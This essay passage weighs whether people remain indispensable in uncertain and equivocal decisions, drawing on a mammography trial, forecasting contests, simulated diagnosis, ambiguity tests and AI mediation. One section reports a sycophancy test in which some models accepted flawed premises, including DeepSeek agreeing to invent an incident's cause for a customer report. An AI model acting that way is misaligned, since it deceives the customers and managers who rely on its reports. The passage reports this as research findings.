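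It is harder to say whether this is synergy. The pair found 15 more cancers than the AI did as the only first reader. It must also have found more than one radiologist would have, since even two found only 250. But a single flag was enough to send a scan to discussion, so adding a reader could not reduce the number of cancers found or the number of false alarms. The pair recalled 680 more women who turned out not to have cancer than the AI did. A fairer comparison would make the AI more sensitive until it led to as many recalls as the pair, and then count the cancers again. The trial cannot provide that comparison because it used one fixed setting.

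Radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged, so it never really worked alone. Dembrower and colleagues credit part of the trial's success to the radiologists' skill at dismissing false alarms. The trial is closer to Jarrahi's model than most of the laboratory experiments are, because AI helped search a large volume of images and people judged the doubtful ones together.

The radiologists may have dismissed too many of the AI's flags. In a follow-up analysis, they recalled 14.2 percent of the women whose scans a radiologist had flagged but only 4.6 percent of those the AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was more common when the flag had come from the AI, as Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. The radiologists could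 have been recalling only the AI's most convincing cases, which would also explain this difference. But they also knew that two colleagues had looked at those scans and seen nothing suspicious, and the researchers think this made them less likely to recall the women. Women who were not recalled had no biopsies, so the trial cannot show how many cancers the AI spotted but the radiologists missed in their discussion.

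## Are uncertainty and equivocality still the human's part?

In 2018 Jarrahi had good reason to expect that people would stay indispensable when decisions were uncertain or equivocal. AI systems were still narrow and needed to learn from many past cases, and a company choosing between two investors does not have many past cases. Other decision software followed explicit rules and could work on a problem only after someone had turned it into numbers and categories. To do that, the person had to decide what the problem was, which is often the hardest part of an equivocal decision.

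A manager can now describe a problem to a language model in a few untidy paragraphs, leave out many of the facts, and still get a recommendation with reasons. According to *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), such a model can infer missing context, but it may also fail to notice that a request is ambiguous, or fill the gaps with invented details. AI can therefore attempt the parts of a decision that Jarrahi left mainly to people, and researchers have begun to measure how well it handles them.

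### Whether both conditions call for intuition

Jarrahi had people lead under both uncertainty and equivocality because he thought both called for intuition. According to a theoretical argument from 2019, intuition beats analysis when equivocality is high, but uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer it. The argument starts from Daft and Lengel's distinction between missing information (uncertainty) and conflicting interpretations (equivocality). Analysis works by breaking a problem into parts and dealing with them in order. Managers can still do this when information is missing, since they can often gather it or estimate the odds. They can't when interpretations conflict, because there is no agreed way to divide up the problem and they have to keep several views of it in mind at once.

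The evidence for this is thin. In 2013 Rusou and colleagues asked people to pick the nicer of two faces or the multiplication with the larger result. Taste in faces has no right answer, so the researchers checked for consistency. Someone who prefers face A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Intuition produced more consistent choices between faces, and analysis produced more consistent choices between multiplications. But consistent choices can still be bad ones, and picking a face is very different from picking a strategy.

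If the argument is right, AI could take over much of the work under uncertainty, but equivocal decisions would still call for intuition. That would fit Jarrahi's remark that the human role is secure "especially" under equivocality. But it would not show that the intuition has to be human, because the argument rests on a contrast between intuition and computers that follow explicit rules one step at a time, whereas language models learn from examples.

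### Predicting what will happen

Forecasting contests test one kind of uncertainty directly, because nobody knows the answers when the contest starts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Typical questions in the previous round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

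As a team, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Ranked individually, they still took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The gap also depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

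*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* offers a second comparison, between AI and people with an outstanding record of prediction, although the human forecasts date from 2024. Together, the two comparisons make it hard to argue that people are generally better than machines at judging an uncertain future.

In a contest, however, the organizers write the questions. Jarrahi's idea of uncertainty includes not knowing what the alternatives are, and a manager often has to think of them before anyone can make a forecast. The manager also needs to know what would happen under each alternative, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls a conditional forecast. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual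 improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose companies that accept money from a large corporation tend to earn less three years later. They may have accepted the money because they were already in trouble, in which case the investor did not cause the poor results. The owners need to know what the money would do to their own company. To address this problem, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result.

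Jarrahi expected human judgment to matter most in situations without precedent. The progress of AI is one such situation, and Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. This is only one subject, but intuition gave the human forecasters no visible advantage.

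### Finding out what is missing

Unlike a forecaster, who is given the question, a doctor has to work out what to ask. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a simulation that tested this skill. Several AI agents acted as a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests, debating the possibilities and settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent against 47 percent.

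Physicians without reference materials solved only 22 percent of the very hard cases, Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24. Textbooks and internet searches helped, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap. Much of the system's advantage came from stronger general-purpose language models, not just from software built for medicine, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

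This fits poorly with one detail of the 2018 division of labor. In LaFaro's summary of the paper, people choose where to look for data and AI processes it. Here the system chose where to look, and it chose well enough to outperform people making the same choices.

The comparison favored the AI because the physicians were generalists working alone, while hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft planned a hospital study.

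Diagnosis also differs from many management decisions. Every case in the test had a known right answer, and asking the right question brought out a true finding. An investor may have reasons to hide the truth, and owners have dinner with one partly to notice this. Even after years of working together, the owners may disagree about whether they chose the right investor.

### Interpreting an ambiguous situation

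Besides a good interpretation, an equivocal decision requires someone to notice that the situation can be read in several ways. The people involved then have to agree on a reading, and if they don't, someone needs the authority to settle the matter. AI could be good at noticing the different readings without being able to do the other tasks.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested interpretation with 30 management scenarios, each containing three ambiguities. In one, a company has developed Kai, an AI companion, and its test users are becoming emotionally dependent on it. The company's constitution forbids features that create dependency, but a new investor wants as many users as possible to return every day. The product must also achieve "broad market adoption," which nobody has defined. The company can expand aggressively, add ethical guardrails or require medical oversight.

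Four models had to name the three kinds of ambiguity in each scenario from a list of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 95.6 percent of its answers correct, and DeepSeek 3.2 did worst, with 83.3 percent. Random guessing would have scored 75 percent, so these scores are less impressive than they look. They imply that Gemini found the right set of three in 26 of the 30 scenarios and DeepSeek in 15. Unlike the models, a manager with a real problem would not know how many kinds of ambiguity to look for.

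Three management researchers then answered Gemini's questions about the ambiguities. Gemini recommended a decision for each scenario with all three ambiguities in place, with one left, and with none. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, graded the recommendations from 1 to 5. Resolving every ambiguity raised the score for respecting the constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. The justifications improved too, but the score for how easily a manager could carry out the recommendation did not change significantly, so a plan that sounds practical does not show that the AI has understood the problem.

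The improvement shows that clear instructions help, but it doesn't show that human intuition does. The researchers supplied facts and priorities, and in the Kai scenario even the outcome of a future safety summit, which a real manager could not have known. Gemini recommended ethical guardrails for Kai both before and after this help. Before the help, Gemini had reasoned that the company's principle should override the investor's demand, which is the same priority the human experts set.

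It is also hard to say what counts as a good answer. Sixteen managers graded ten of the recommendations to check Claude's grading. Their average ratings ranked the recommendations much as Claude's did, but individual managers barely agreed with each other (the average correlation was 0.16), perhaps partly because they gave nearly everything high marks.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested the models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken premise. They inserted a flawed instruction into each of three scenarios. Claude challenged all three, while DeepSeek accepted all three, including an order to invent the cause of an incident for a report to a customer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini refused that order, but both accepted a plan for a product to address worldwide loneliness that counted 100 users in the first month as broad adoption. The test shows that the models differ,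 but it had only one scenario for each kind of flaw, so it can't show how often any of them fails. All four models are about a year old or more.

Sycophancy could do particular harm when people disagree. If one founder describes the corporation's money to an AI system as a rescue and the other describes it as a takeover, the system may tell each they are right. Both would then return to the discussion more certain.

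### Persuading people and building agreement

Jarrahi has said that the social side of decisions belongs to people. "Emotional intelligence is our capability," he told LaFaro in 2024, adding that technology cannot understand it as people can.

AI already does well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and two colleagues reported in *Communications Psychology* that six language models averaged 81 percent on five standard tests, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original validation studies. The tests ask, for example, what someone in a described situation probably feels or how best to respond. Jarrahi could fairly reply that choosing the right answer is not the same as understanding an emotion. The tests also describe the situation in words, whereas a manager in a tense meeting must first notice that a colleague is upset.

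AI can also be persuasive. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people take part in short online debates. When GPT-4 had personal details such as the other person's age and politics, it did better than human opponents in 64 percent of the debates where one side was more persuasive. Without these details, it did about as well as people.

Winning a debate with a stranger may not help a divided group agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues studied this problem more directly in a 2024 paper in *Science*. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those human mediators wrote, and the groups became less divided.

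Negotiation adds conflicting interests. Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2025 on a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Agents with a warm manner tended to get better results, much as human negotiators might. But the agents negotiated only with each other, so the competition cannot show how well one would handle an angry supplier or an anxious co-founder.

In 2018, Jarrahi left consensus building to people, but the experiments suggest that AI can do some of it too. However, none of the experiments followed people who had to keep working together under the agreement they reached. Colleagues also may not want a machine in that role. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite research in which AI agents that seemed too autonomous or too human threatened people's sense of identity and reduced their trust.

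### Having the authority to decide

Suppose an AI mediator proposes terms that both founders consider fair. The terms bind nobody until the founders accept them. If the founders cannot agree, a board or a majority shareholder may settle the dispute. That power comes from the company's rules, which the founders accepted, and not from skill at forecasting.

The founders could let an AI system decide, and its record might be a good reason to do so, but they would still have to answer for that choice. In the Kai scenario, Gemini put the company's principle above the investor's demand. Even if this was the right priority, the investor could reasonably ask who had chosen it and whom to hold responsible if the product failed.

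Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes a way to keep this authority with people. The AI would propose and test ideas, while the responsible expert would control the goals, the standard of evidence and the final commitment. The AI would list the premises on which a decision depends and mark each one as a draft, contested, committed or rejected. If an important premise were still a draft or contested, the system would block the decision unless the expert overrode it and the system logged the risk. For the company owners, one such premise might be that the corporation will let them choose their own projects. The AI could suggest that they ask for this in writing before they sign.

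Jain offers no data on whether this works, and the design suits a single expert better than two founders with equal power. The proposal leaves open how to represent conflicts that the parties cannot reconcile.

Authority gives people a role even if their intuition is no better than the AI's, but the founders might use it only to approve whatever the AI recommended. To use it well, they would need to understand the decision and be able to reject the AI's recommendation.

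### What would settle each question

A company that funds many small projects could test Jarrahi's prediction about uncertainty by randomly assigning the final choice to managers, to AI, or to managers with AI advice, and comparing the results after several years. The projects least like anything in the company's past would matter most. If AI alone chose those projects as well as managers did, with or without AI advice, the prediction would be wrong for decisions of that kind.

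A test of interpretation could use documents from real disputes that have ended. Experienced managers and AI would each identify what the parties disagreed about, without being told how many ambiguities to find. The parties could then judge the answers without knowing which ones came from AI.

Researchers could test agreement by randomly assigning teams in conflict to a human mediator, an AI mediator or both. They would need to check a year later whether the teams had kept their agreements, since a statement everyone likes at first may not last.

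Authority is harder to test. An experiment could show whether employees accept an AI system's ruling as readily as a manager's, but they may accept a ruling because they have no choice. Whether an organization should give AI the final say depends on who would answer for its mistakes and whether the people affected could challenge them.
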